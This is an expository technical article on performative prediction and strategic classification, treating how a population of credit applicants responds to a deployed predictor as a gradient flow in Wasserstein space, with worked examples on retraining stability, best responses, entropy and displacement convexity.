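# Performative prediction and strategic classification as gradient flows in Wasserstein space

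## Predictors that change the population they score

In performative prediction, the data depend on the predictor in use. In the standard example, a lender fits a model to past borrowers, scores new applicants with it, and rejects those whose predicted risk of default is too high. If applicants know or guess which features bring approval, they pay down a credit card or close an account before they apply. The lender now faces a population unlike the one it trained on, so it retrains, and the applicants adjust again. A prediction can also change the outcome itself, because a high predicted risk brings a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

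Computer scientists have studied how people game their features as strategic classification since the mid-2010s, and the wider problem of models that change the population they score as performative prediction since 2020. In most of that work, the population responds immediately and fully each time a new model goes live. A newer approach models the response in continuous time, as a gradient flow of the whole feature distribution. It still uses the vocabulary of the simpler theory and addresses several of the same questions.

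### From a predictor to a population

Let x be the parameters of the predictor, such as the weights in a credit score, and let z be the data for one person, which include the features and, where the loss function needs it, an outcome y such as default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) added one object to ordinary supervised learning, a distribution map D that gives the population D(x) produced by deploying x. The learner, here the lender, usually does not know D and sees only the populations its own deployments produce.

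A loss ℓ(z; x) measures how badly x predicts for person z. In ordinary learning one averages it over a fixed distribution. Here x enters twice, through the loss and through the population, and it helps to pull the two roles apart. Write R(x, x′) for the average loss of predictor x′ on the population D(x). The performative risk of x is then R(x, x), its loss once people have responded to it. There are two ways for a predictor to count as good:

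- A performative optimum minimizes R(x, x) over all x.
- A performatively stable point is an x for which no x′ has R(x, x′) below R(x, x). On the population that x has brought about, no other predictor does better.

A lender that retrains at a stable point gets the same model back, but one that retrains at a performative optimum may switch to a model that looks better on today's data and then do worse once people have responded.

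Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to distinguish performative stability from performative optimality. Each person has a feature u, either +1 or −1, and the predictor announces a probability 1/2 + xu that the person's outcome is 1. The true probability is 1/2 + μu + εxu, so the announcement makes the outcome it favors more likely. With μ = 0.2, ε = 0.25 and squared loss, the best x would be 0.2 if announcements had no effect. The stable point satisfies x = 0.2 + 0.25x, so x ≈ 0.267. The performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4. The performative risks of these three predictors are 0.190, 0.179 and 0.170, respectively.

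The optimal predictor is overconfident but has a lower loss than the stable one, because its extreme predictions make outcomes less random and therefore easier to predict. For people with u = +1, the stable predictor predicts 0.767, and the outcome occurs 76.7% of the time. The optimal predictor predicts 0.9, and the outcome occurs 80% of the time. "Optimal" here refers to the learner's loss, so the optimal predictor isn't necessarily good for the people it scores.

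### How far the population moves

Any guarantee about retraining needs a limit on how much D changes with x, and stating that limit requires a distance between populations. The usual choice is the Wasserstein distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least movement needed to turn one pile into the other. Suppose a population consists of two applicants, with 1 and 3 open credit lines, and these numbers become 2 and 5 after a new model goes live. Matching 1 with 2 and 3 with 5 gives moves of 1 and 2, or 1.5 on average. The crossed matching gives moves of 4 and 1, or 2.5 on average. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smaller average, 1.5. The Wasserstein-2 distance, which gradient flows use, squares the moves before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives √((1 + 4)/2), or about 1.58. It is never smaller than the Wasserstein-1 distance.

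The map D has sensitivity ε if, for every pair of predictors,

W₁(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ ε‖x − x′‖.

In the coin example, raising x by 0.1 changes the outcome for 2.5% of people. Each change has length one, so the sensitivity is 0.025/0.1 = 0.25.

Some real responses violate this condition. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of public schools that assign extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In Wisconsin data, the likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff. When many students are close to the cutoff, a tiny change in x can alter a large part of the population, so no finite ε satisfies the condition.

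### Why retraining settles down

Let G(x) be the predictor that minimizes the loss on D(x). Repeated risk minimization is the procedure xₜ₊₁ = G(xₜ). In each round, we deploy xₜ, people respond, and we fit the best model xₜ₊₁ to the resulting population. The fixed points of this procedure are exactly the stable points.

Perdomo and colleagues make two assumptions about the loss. It is strongly convex with constant γ, which means that as a function of x it curves upward at least as fast as (γ/2)‖x‖², for every z. It is also smooth with constant β: the gradient with respect to x changes by at most β for each unit of change in x, and by at most β for each unit of change in z. Their main theorem is that if

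εβ/γ < 1,

then there is exactly one stable point, and repeated risk minimization converges to it from any start, with the remaining distance shrinking each round at least by the factor εβ/γ.

The argument is short. Take two predictors x and x′. On the population D(x′) the average gradient of the loss vanishes at G(x′), because G(x′) is the minimizer there. Keep the model G(x′) and swap the population D(x′) for D(x). The two populations are at most ε‖x − x′‖ apart, and each unit of movement in z changes the gradient by at most β, so the average gradient at G(x′) now has size at most βε‖x − x′‖. But G(x) is the minimizer on D(x), and with curvature γ the gradient at a distance d from a minimizer has size at least γd. Therefore

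γ‖G(x) − G(x′)‖ ≤ βε‖x − x′‖.

Dividing by γ shows that retraining shrinks the distance between any two predictors to at most εβ/γ times its previous value, so Banach's fixed-point theorem gives a unique stable point. The same conclusion holds if the parameters must stay in a convex set and the minimizer lies on its boundary, but an inequality then replaces the condition that the gradient is zero. The ratio εβ/γ compares the population's response, which drives the retrained models apart, with the curvature, which pulls them together.

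In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.25. Starting from 0.2, retraining gives 0.25, 0.2625 and 0.2656, already close to the limit of 0.267. Convergence slows sharply as the factor approaches 1. Cutting the distance to the limit a hundredfold takes 7 rounds at a factor of 0.5, 44 at 0.9 and about 460 at 0.99.

Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss changes by at most L per unit of movement in z, every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every performative optimum. Let d be the distance between a stable point s and an optimum o. Because s minimizes the loss on D(s), strong convexity makes R(s, o) exceed R(s, s) by at least γd²/2. Because o is an optimum, R(o, o) is no larger than R(s, s), so R(s, o) also exceeds R(o, o) by at least γd²/2. But R(s, o) and R(o, o) are losses of the same predictor on populations at most εd apart, so they differ by at most Lεd. Therefore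 γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ. For the coin, with x between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.133. The bound does not require εβ/γ to be below 1, but it is too large to be useful when people respond strongly or the loss is steep in z.

### At the threshold and past it

A one-dimensional example from the same work shows that no general theorem under these assumptions can allow a ratio above the threshold. Everyone has the same outcome, 1 + εx, and the learner minimizes the squared loss (y − x)². Here β = γ, so the ratio is ε, and retraining gives G(x) = 1 + εx. With ε = 0.5, starting from 0, the sequence is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. With ε = 1 it is 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, and no stable point exists. With ε = 2 it is 1, 3, 7, 15 and again grows without limit, although there is a stable point at −1.

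Whether retraining converges also depends on the curvature of the loss. Suppose the predictor has one parameter x between −1 and 1, the loss is yx, which is linear in x, and everyone's outcome y is εx for some ε > 0. When x is positive, y is positive and the loss is minimized at −1, and when x is negative, it is minimized at +1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and +1 forever, however small ε is.

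Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that the convergence rate cannot be improved either, because for some problem meeting the assumptions the error shrinks no faster than by a factor of εβ/γ a round. They then let the learner train on a weighted combination of all the populations it has seen. Under the original assumptions, this improves the factor by at most two, since for some problems the error falls no faster than by a factor of εβ/(2γ) a round whatever the weights. Averaging the last two populations raises the convergence threshold from 1 to about 1.155 under a different notion of sensitivity, which compares densities by their chi-squared divergence and ignores how far mass moves. In their credit-scoring simulation, using two populations instead of one nearly halved the amount by which a model's loss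 shifted when people responded to it, and longer windows added less.

The condition also loosens when some people do not react. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the factor shrinks in proportion to the fraction of the data that responds. If 40% stays the same regardless of what the lender does, the ratio becomes 0.6εβ/γ, and the rest of the population can be two-thirds more sensitive before the guarantee stops applying.

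When the response is strong, even a cleverer method than retraining almost certainly could not find stable points efficiently in the worst case. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that computing an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a margin proportional to the precision required. Computing Nash equilibria in general games is also PPAD-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. The construction uses the loss ½‖x‖² − x·z and puts the whole population at a single point g(x). The retrained model is then g(x), so the stable points are the fixed points of g. If T is a map whose fixed points are hard to find, then g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x) has the same fixed points, and a small λ keeps its sensitivity barely above 1. The problem stays hard when the loss is quadratic, the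 population shifts as an affine function of x, and the parameters range over a box.

A learner can avoid this problem by randomizing. Farina and Perdomo let it draw a model from a mixture each time it deploys, and they count the mixture as stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the populations that the mixture brings about. An online learning algorithm has vanishing regret if its average loss over T rounds approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight as T grows. Running any such algorithm for T rounds and then picking uniformly among its T models gives a mixture that is stable up to the regret divided by T, even if the map D is discontinuous. This works because such algorithms already have guarantees against an adversary who chooses the data after seeing the model, and a responding population is a mild case of that adversary. The error falls roughly as 1/T for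 strongly convex losses and as 1/√T for losses that are only convex.

Suppose the outcome is 0 when the prediction x is at least 1/2 and 1 when x is below it. No stable point exists, and plain retraining alternates between 0 and 1. If the learner instead starts from 0 and fits each model to all past data, it deploys 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and so on, converging to 1/2, which is also the performative optimum here. If the learner randomizes among models, two identical applicants may be scored by different models, a drawback the loss does not measure. The learner can avoid this when the loss is well behaved and the population responds weakly, as in the theorem of 2020. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves that under those conditions one can convert a stable mixture into a single stable model.

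### The applicant's own decision

So far D is a black box. Strategic classification fills it with people who want something. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier f with values +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and a Contestant, who sees f and may alter his features before the Jury classifies him. A person who starts at z moves to the z′ that maximizes

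f(z′) − c(z, z′),

where c(z, z′) is the cost of getting from z to z′. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so people move only if they can reach some accepted z′ for less than 2. Hardt and colleagues open with the number of books in a household, which correlates with a child's success at school. An admissions office that used it would soon be dealing with parents who had bought an attic full of unread ones.

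For example, suppose applicants' scores are uniform between 0 and 10, each point of improvement costs 1, acceptance is worth 2, and the lender accepts everyone with a score of at least 5. Applicants who start between 3 and 5 all move to exactly 5, which leaves a gap in the distribution from 3 to 5 and puts a fifth of the population at the cutoff. If the creditworthy applicants are those who started above 5, the lender does better to publish a cutoff of 7, because exactly those applicants will then end up at or above it. The lender then makes no mistakes, but creditworthy applicants who started between 5 and 7 have to pay to raise their scores to 7.

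Each individual in this example either jumps or stays, but the population as a whole responds smoothly. If the cutoff rises by a small amount h, the fifth of applicants stacked there move up by h, which contributes 0.2h to the Wasserstein-1 distance. About 0.1h of all applicants, those just above 3, no longer find the climb worthwhile and remain two points below the cutoff, which contributes another 0.2h. The total is about 0.4h, so the sensitivity is about 0.4.

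The cost in this example is separable, meaning it has the form max{0, c₂(z′) − c₁(z)}. For separable costs, Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that learns a classifier close to the best possible one against gaming. They also proved that approximating the best classifier is NP-hard for general costs, even ones that behave like ordinary distances.

Perdomo and colleagues use a smoother version in their credit simulation. Applicants want to lower a linear risk score x·z and pay a quadratic cost ‖z′ − z‖²/(2ε) for changing their features. Maximizing −x·z′ − ‖z′ − z‖²/(2ε) gives the best response

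z′ = z − εx.

Everyone shifts by the same vector, and replacing x by x′ changes that shift by ε‖x − x′‖. The constant ε is the sensitivity of the map and also measures how easy manipulation is. The experiment used data on 18,357 people from a public credit data set, with three of ten features open to manipulation (the use of credit lines, the number of open lines and the number of real-estate loans). The lender repeatedly retrained a regularized logistic regression. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε.

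The simulation also suggests that the theory's conditions for convergence are stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues tested a variant in which the lender takes a single gradient step between deployments. It also converged for small ε, although none of the values they tried met their theorem's condition for that variant. The constants β, γ and ε describe the worst case over all people and predictors, and a given population may never come near it.

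In game-theoretic terms, the lender that anticipates the response and commits to the best rule is playing a Stackelberg equilibrium, which is the same as a performative optimum. A lender that retrains doesn't anticipate the response, and if it settles, it settles at a stable point, which Anagnostides and colleagues liken to a Nash equilibrium. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference between the two literatures is that strategic classification specifies people's utilities, while performative prediction assumes only that the response is smooth. Assuming only smoothness makes the convergence theorem widely applicable, but it also means the theorem doesn't explain why people moved or how they got there.

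### What the map leaves out

Time is the most obvious omission. Perdomo and colleagues require that deploying the same model on two occasions produce the same distribution, so the population has no memory and no speed. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, gave it a memory. In their model the population after a deployment depends on the population before it,

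ρₜ = Tr(ρₜ₋₁; xₜ),

where ρ is the distribution of the people who respond and Tr is a fixed transition map. They assume that Tr moves by at most ε times the change in ρ plus ε times the change in x. If ε is below 1 and the lender keeps deploying the same x, the population settles at a distribution belonging to that x. Retraining every round converges if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, which is stricter than the old condition.

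A unit change in x moves the population by up to ε in the first round, that displacement carries over to add up to ε² in the second, and so on, for a total of ε/(1 − ε). Replacing ε in the original theorem with this long-run sensitivity gives exactly the stricter condition. Memory can therefore make a stable system unstable. For example, if everyone's outcome is 1 + 0.6x and the learner minimizes squared loss, retraining converges to 2.5. If the outcome also retains 0.6 of its previous value, each retrained model is 1 plus 1.2 times the previous one, which grows without limit.

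Delays in reacting to a model also affect people unequally. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of credit applicants. One group reacted to the current model, another to the model from one round earlier, and the third to the model from two rounds earlier. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest. The difference later disappeared, so analysing only the stable point would have missed it.

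A transition map still leaves open what the population looks like while it moves. In one of the examples of Brown and colleagues, a share δ of the old distribution gives way to D(x) each round:

Tr(ρ; x) = (1 − δ)ρ + δD(x).

With δ = 0.2, about two-thirds of the population has moved from the old features to the new ones after five rounds. Mass jumps directly from one to the other, so nobody is ever in between. But a borrower who cuts card use from 90% of the limit to 30% passes through 60%, and a lender that retrains in the meantime trains on people at 60%. Two populations with the same start and end points can therefore give the lender quite different data along the way.

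People may also respond to one another. In strategic classification, the Contestant considers only the classifier and his own starting point, but applicants may copy a neighbour who got a loan or avoid a strategy that too many others have adopted. D(x) could describe the final result of these interactions, but it wouldn't show whether the population reaches that result, or which of several possible results it reaches. A gradient flow starts from a law of motion for ρ, under which people change their features gradually and the force on each person can depend on where the others are.

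## From individual adjustment to a gradient flow of the distribution

Suppose the lender deploys a predictor x and leaves it in place. Each person has a private cost J(z, x), which falls as the score improves and rises as the features become harder to maintain. People change z gradually, in the direction that lowers this cost fastest:

dz/dt = −∇J(z, x),

where ∇ is the gradient in z. Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows*, build their model of a population on this rule. It demands less of people than the best response in strategic classification does, because a person needs to know only which small changes would help.

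For example, let z be the share of a credit limit that a borrower uses, and let J(z, x) = xz + ½(z − 0.9)². The first term is the effect on the score, and the second is the inconvenience of moving away from the usual 90%. With x = 0.6, J is lowest at z = 0.3, and the rule becomes dz/dt = −(z − 0.3). A borrower who starts at 90% follows z = 0.3 + 0.6e^(−t), passing 60% at t ≈ 0.69 and 40% at t ≈ 1.79, and then gradually approaches 30%.

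### Counting people

Let ρ(z) be the density of people at z, and v(z) their velocity there. With a single feature, consider the interval from a to b. If people are moving to the right, they enter at a at the rate ρ(a)v(a) and leave at b at the rate ρ(b)v(b). Nobody appears or vanishes on the way, so the number inside changes by the difference between the two. Dividing by the length of the interval and letting it shrink gives ∂ρ/∂t = −∂(ρv)/∂z. The same count over a small box, for several features, gives the continuity equation

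∂ρ/∂t = −div(ρv),

in which div(ρv) is the net outflow per unit of volume. If borrowers start out spread evenly between 30% and 90%, then by t ≈ 0.69 everyone's distance from 30% has halved. The population is now spread evenly between 30% and 60%, at twice the density.

The continuity equation covers any motion in which people pass through the points in between. Santambrogio (2016), in *{Euclidean, Metric, and Wasserstein} Gradient Flows*, gives the precise theorem: a population that moves at finite speed in Wasserstein-2 distance always solves the equation for some velocity field, and the smallest root-mean-square velocity among such fields equals that speed. The equation doesn't cover jumps. If a share h of the population jumps a distance of 1 during a time h, the Wasserstein-2 distance covered is √h and the speed is 1/√h, which grows without bound as h shrinks. A population that gradually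 swaps its old distribution for a new one, as in the mixing example of Brown and colleagues, therefore isn't a flow of this kind.

### From an energy to a velocity

So far a person's velocity depends only on that person's own features. To let it also depend on other people, we start from an energy G(ρ), which assigns a single number to the whole population. The simplest energy is the average private cost, ∫J dρ.

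The first variation of G measures how the energy responds when a few people move. Change ρ to ρ + hχ, where h is small and χ sums to zero, because whatever mass leaves one place must arrive at another. The first variation δG/δρ is the function of z for which

G(ρ + hχ) ≈ G(ρ) + h ∫ (δG/δρ) χ dz.

Moving a small share h of people from z to z′ therefore changes the energy by about h(δG/δρ(z′) − δG/δρ(z)). Adding a constant to δG/δρ does not affect this change.

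The first variation of the average private cost is J itself. The first variation of an interaction energy ½∬W(z − z′)dρ(z)dρ(z′) with a symmetric kernel W is the average of W(z − z′) over everyone else's position z′. If W(u) = u², this energy is the variance, and its first variation is the squared distance from the mean, plus a constant. To first order, moving 1% of people from two units above the mean to one unit above lowers the variance by 0.01 × (4 − 1) = 0.03. The exact fall is 0.0301, because the mean also shifts slightly.

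A person moving with velocity v sees the first variation change at the rate ∇(δG/δρ)·v, so the energy changes at the rate

dG/dt = ∫ ∇(δG/δρ)·v dρ.

Now compare all velocity fields with the same root-mean-square size, that is, the same speed in Wasserstein-2 distance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the energy falls fastest when v is proportional to −∇(δG/δρ). Taking v equal to it and substituting in the continuity equation gives the Wasserstein gradient flow of G:

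∂ρ/∂t = div(ρ ∇ δG/δρ).

The energy G then falls at the rate ∫‖∇(δG/δρ)‖² dρ, and the distribution stops moving only when the gradient of δG/δρ is zero wherever there are people. When G is the average private cost, v = −∇J, the rule we started from.

The population lowers G without any coordination, since each person descends δG/δρ at their own position and takes everyone else as given. But G need not equal people's average cost. Suppose J = z²/2 and people dislike resembling each other, with W(u) = −0.375u². Half the population is at r and half at −r. The pull towards 0 has strength r and the push from the other half has strength 0.75r, so everyone moves inward. The energy is 0.125r², which falls as r shrinks. Each person's own cost, J plus the average of W, is −0.25r², which rises as r shrinks. Each person moves in the direction that would lower their own cost if others stayed put, but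 everyone ends up worse off because nobody counts the crowding they impose on others.

The choice of distance is also an assumption about people. Santambrogio points out that the heat equation is the steepest descent of one energy in Wasserstein-2 distance and of a different energy in a distance that compares densities point by point. Using Wasserstein-2 distance means assuming that the effort of moving grows with the square of the distance moved, and that a unit of one feature is as hard to change as a unit of another.

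### Random changes appear as entropy

People's features also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the score, such as a repair bill that pushes up card use. To include this, add independent Brownian motion B to each person's path:

dz = −∇J dt + √(2α) dB.

During a short time τ the noise shifts a person by roughly s = √(2ατ), up or down with equal chance. The density at z therefore becomes the average of ρ(z − s) and ρ(z + s), which is about ρ + ½s²ρ″, or ρ + ατρ″. Adding this to the downhill motion gives the Fokker–Planck equation,

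∂ρ/∂t = div(ρ∇J) + αΔρ,

where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives. Because ∇ρ equals ρ∇log ρ, the last term is also div(ρ∇(α log ρ)), and log ρ is, up to a constant, the first variation of ∫ρ log ρ dz. The noisy population is therefore following the gradient flow of

G(ρ) = ∫J dρ + α∫ρ log ρ dz.

*The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation* (Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto, 1998) established this link between diffusion and steepest descent. The integral ∫ρ log ρ dz is the negative of the entropy and is large for concentrated populations, so lowering it spreads people out. In models of strategic populations, a relative entropy penalty with weight α is equivalent to adding α∫ρ log ρ dz to the objective and −α log of the reference density to the private cost.

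The energy is lowest when J + α log ρ is constant, so the population settles at a density proportional to exp(−J/α). For the card users with α = 0.01, this is a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, if we ignore the limits at 0% and 100%.

The same density would result if nobody moved at random and everyone had the velocity −∇J − α∇log ρ, whose second term steers people away from crowded places. Records of individuals can distinguish the two cases, but successive snapshots of the population can't. At equilibrium, borrowers who move at random keep moving, while those who follow this velocity stand still.

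### One time step is a best response

Jordan and colleagues did not work with the differential equation alone. They divided time into steps of length τ and chose each new population by a minimization:

ρₖ₊₁ minimizes G(ρ) + W₂(ρ, ρₖ)²/(2τ).

This is the Jordan–Kinderlehrer–Otto step. The second term keeps the new population close to the current one, and it penalizes movement more heavily when the time step τ is shorter. Since ρₖ₊₁ = ρₖ is always allowed, every step lowers the energy by at least W₂(ρₖ₊₁, ρₖ)²/(2τ). For the energy with private cost and entropy, Jordan and colleagues proved that each step has exactly one solution and that the sequence converges to the solution of the Fokker–Planck equation as τ goes to zero.

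Without entropy or interaction, the step is exactly the best response of strategic classification with a quadratic moving cost. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the least mean squared move, so choosing the new population together with each person's move from z to z′ means minimizing the average of

J(z′, x) + ‖z′ − z‖²/(2τ)

over all ways of sending people anywhere. One person's destination doesn't restrict another's, so the average is lowest when each person minimizes this expression separately. That is a best response with reward −J, and the equivalence holds for steps of any length. Entropy would break it, because log ρ at a destination depends on who else goes there.

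With a linear score, J = x·z, the minimizer is z′ = z − τx. Perdomo and colleagues used the shift z − εx in their credit simulation, so their ε, the ease of manipulation, corresponds to τ, the length of time people have had to respond. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes a more general quadratic cost, which weights the features by a matrix Q, as a common choice. If the moving cost is (z′ − z)ᵀQ(z′ − z)/(2τ), with Q positive definite, the same calculation gives z′ = z − τQ⁻¹x, so people change the higher-cost features more slowly.

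The flow is a long sequence of small best responses. It differs from ordinary strategic classification in the starting point used to measure the cost of a move. Perdomo and colleagues draw each applicant's starting point z from a base distribution that predates any classifier, and they measure the cost of every move from z. If the lender keeps x in place for ten rounds, applicants are still at z − εx in the tenth. In the flow, each step starts where the last one ended, so ten steps move people by 10τx, and under a purely linear score they keep drifting for as long as x stays deployed.

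For the card users, a single best response with τ = 1 takes a borrower from 90% to 60%. Ten steps of length 0.1 take the borrower to 53.1%, and the continuous flow reaches 52.1% at t = 1. The flow then continues toward 30%, but if the penalty for moving is always measured from the original 90%, the borrower stays at 60%.

The right description depends on the feature. Closing an account takes effort only once, but keeping a balance low may take effort every month, in which case J must include the pull back to the old level. A single J for everybody can't account for each person's starting point unless the modeller records that point as an extra, fixed feature. A penalty on the population's distance from a reference distribution is a weaker substitute, because two people can trade places without changing the distribution or the penalty.

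### Why a hard threshold gives no gradient

A small change in z usually doesn't affect the outcome of a yes-or-no classifier. J is then flat on both sides of the cutoff and drops abruptly at it, so −∇J is zero for nearly everyone and, without noise, nobody moves. Under best response, however, people within reach of the cutoff jump exactly to it. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) derives this pattern for any cost that grows with the distance moved.

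As the time step τ goes to zero, the total movement also goes to zero. Suppose acceptance is worth 2 and moving a distance d reduces utility by d²/(2τ). Rejected people then jump to the cutoff if they are less than 2√τ away, which is a distance of 0.2 when τ = 0.01 and 0.02 when τ = 0.0001. They all jump in the first step, and everyone still rejected is too far away to jump in any later step.

A gradient flow therefore needs a smooth score, and the choice of score determines how fast each person moves. Suppose applicants want a low predicted probability of default p, and the predictor is logistic, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−x·z)). If J is p itself, people move at speed p(1 − p)‖x‖, so an applicant at p = 0.5 moves about 25 times as fast as one at p = 0.99. If J is −log(1 − p), the speed is p‖x‖, and the applicant at 0.99 moves about twice as fast as the one at 0.5. In both cases, people whom a cutoff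 would already accept keep improving their scores.

Best responses can also be computed without smoothing the reward. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, search for the lowest-cost move that brings the classifier's underlying continuous score above zero, subject to the cost staying below 2. The search uses the gradients of that score, and anyone for whom it finds no worthwhile move stays put. This preserves the jump, which a law of gradual motion can't reproduce.

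### Moving populations and mixing them

Whether the flow converges depends on how the energy changes between one population and another. Two natural ways to go from one population to the other are to mix them and to move the people. Suppose everybody is at 0 in the first population and at 2 in the second. An equal mixture has half the people at 0 and half at 2, whereas moving everybody halfway puts them all at 1.

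McCann (1997), in *A Convexity Principle for Interacting Gases*, introduced the second kind of path to study gases whose particles attract each other. Match the people in ρ₀ with those in ρ₁ so as to minimize the mean squared move, and let everyone travel in a straight line at constant speed. Let ρₛ be the population after a fraction s of the journey. The energy G is displacement convex if G(ρₛ) is a convex function of s for every such pair, and it has convexity constant λ if

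G(ρₛ) ≤ (1 − s)G(ρ₀) + sG(ρ₁) − (λ/2)s(1 − s)W₂(ρ₀, ρ₁)².

Linear convexity is the ordinary convexity inequality, without the last term, for the mixtures (1 − s)ρ₀ + sρ₁.

Neither property implies the other, as the two point masses show. The variance is 0 for each point mass and for the moved population, but 1 for the mixture. It is displacement convex but not linearly convex, because the mixture has a higher variance than either point mass. The average cost ∫J dρ is linear along mixtures for any J, so it is linearly convex. But it is not displacement convex if J(0) = J(2) = 0 and J(1) = 1, because the moved population then has an average cost of 1 while both point masses have an average cost of 0.

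The average cost is displacement convex exactly when J is convex in z, and its convexity constant is λ if J curves upward at least as fast as (λ/2)‖z‖². A convex interaction kernel W also gives a displacement convex energy, but it can't give a positive λ by itself, because shifting everybody by the same amount leaves all differences unchanged. McCann's deeper result is that the entropy term is displacement convex too. For example, the population halfway between normal distributions with standard deviations 1 and 4 has standard deviation 2.5. The integral ∫ρ log ρ dz equals minus the logarithm of the standard deviation, plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, its value at the halfway point is −log 2.5 ≈ −0.92, which is below the average of the two ends, −0.69.

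Of the smooth scores above, the cost −log(1 − p) is convex in z but the cost p is not. The curvature of p can be as low as −0.096‖x‖², so with ‖x‖ = 3 the rest of the private cost must contribute a curvature above 0.87 for λ to be positive. Larger weights in the predictor raise that requirement.

A penalty equal to the squared Wasserstein-2 distance from a reference population is not displacement convex when there are two or more features. In a version of Santambrogio's counterexample, half the reference population is at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0). Another population moves as t runs from −1 to 1, with half its people at (t, 2) and half at (−t, −2). Its squared distance to the reference is 4 at both ends and 5 in the middle. Relative entropy with respect to the reference is displacement convex whenever the negative logarithm of the reference density is convex.

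### Convergence under a fixed predictor

Carrillo, McCann and Villani (2003), in *Kinetic equilibration rates for granular media and related equations*, proved the main result for a single population. Suppose J has convexity constant λ > 0 and W is convex, with or without the entropy term. Then the energy has a unique minimizer ρ∞, the flow has no other resting state, and

G(ρₜ) − G(ρ∞) ≤ e^(−2λt) [G(ρ₀) − G(ρ∞)].

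They also showed that W₂(ρ, ρ∞)² is at most 2/λ times the energy gap, so the distance to equilibrium shrinks at the rate λ.

A pairing argument explains this rate. Start two populations under the same predictor and match their members as the Wasserstein-2 distance does. If a matched pair is at z and z′, the squared distance between them changes at the rate −2(z − z′)·(∇J(z) − ∇J(z′)), which convexity bounds above by −2λ‖z − z′‖². If there is noise, give both members of the pair the same random shocks, which then cancel in the difference. A convex W can't drive the pairs apart on average. Therefore

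W₂(ρₜ, ρ′ₜ) ≤ e^(−λt) W₂(ρ₀, ρ′₀).

Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues point out in *Coupled Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Min-Max and Cooperative Games* (2024) that sharing the noise in this way also works when a second distribution evolves alongside the first. Santambrogio's survey states the single-population result with half this rate, although the lemma before it gives the full rate.

In the card example, λ = 1. If everyone starts at 90% and α = 0.01, the initial distance from equilibrium is 0.608. By t = 1 it has fallen to 0.221, just below the guaranteed upper bound of 0.224.

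Carrillo and colleagues allow some repulsion between people. If the negative curvature of W is at most κ in magnitude, with κ < λ/2, the result still holds with λ − 2κ in place of λ. Without positive curvature, convergence can be much slower. Moving from z = 1 to z = 0.1 takes a person 2.3 units of time under J = z²/2, but 49.5 under J = z⁴/4, which has zero curvature at its minimum. If J has several valleys and there is no noise, people stay in the valley where they began, so the final population depends on the initial one.

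When the theorem applies, the starting population does not affect the long-run distribution, so the flow defines a distribution map of the kind that performative prediction assumes, where D(x) is the equilibrium ρ∞ under x. The pairing argument also bounds the map's sensitivity ε. Suppose a unit change in x changes ∇J by at most M. For two populations under predictors x and x′, the difference in slopes pushes matched people apart at a speed of at most M‖x − x′‖, while convexity pulls them together at λ times their distance. At equilibrium the two populations are therefore at most (M/λ)‖x − x′‖ apart in Wasserstein-2 distance. The Wasserstein-1 distance is never larger, so ε ≤ M/λ. For the card users, M and λ are both 1, and raising x by 0.1 lowers everyone's eventual card use by 0.1, so the bound is exact.

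## What drives the population: reward, entropy penalty and mutual influence

For a fixed predictor x, Conger and colleagues give the population the energy

G(ρ) = ∫J(z, x) dρ + α KL(ρ|ρ̃) + ½∫(W∗ρ) dρ.

Here J includes only the effect of the score, so its integral is the average cost the predictor imposes on people. The entropy penalty uses KL(ρ|ρ̃) = ∫ρ log(ρ/ρ̃) dz, which compares the population with a reference distribution ρ̃, usually the population before the predictor arrived. In the interaction energy, (W∗ρ)(z) is the average of W(z − z′) over other people's features z′, and the factor ½ makes each pair count once.

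The first variation of G is J + α log(ρ/ρ̃) + W∗ρ, up to a constant. If we read the entropy as noise, each person moves according to

dz = [−∇J(z, x) + α∇log ρ̃(z) − ∇(W∗ρ)(z)] dt + √(2α) dB.

The entropy penalty therefore appears twice, as a pull towards places where the reference density is high and as random motion.

### The force from each term

A cost J that is linear in z pushes everyone equally, so it shifts the distribution without changing its shape. A convex J narrows the gap between two people, and a concave J widens it.

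The choice of J can produce odd incentives. In one simulation, Conger and colleagues let ineligible applicants gain whatever the lender loses by misjudging them, which is −log(1 − q) for an applicant whom the predictor approves with probability q. With the slope they chose for the predictor, the force on an applicant is 3q. The force is 0.03 for an applicant with a 1% chance of approval and 2.97 for one with a 99% chance, so it is strongest on the people whose chances can improve least. J is concave here, and the gap between applicants who are ahead and those who are behind widens.

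For a normal reference with mean m and variance s², the entropy penalty pulls a person at z towards m with force α|z − m|/s², while the noise spreads people out. Without reward or interaction, the two effects balance exactly when ρ = ρ̃, and α affects only how fast the population returns to the reference.

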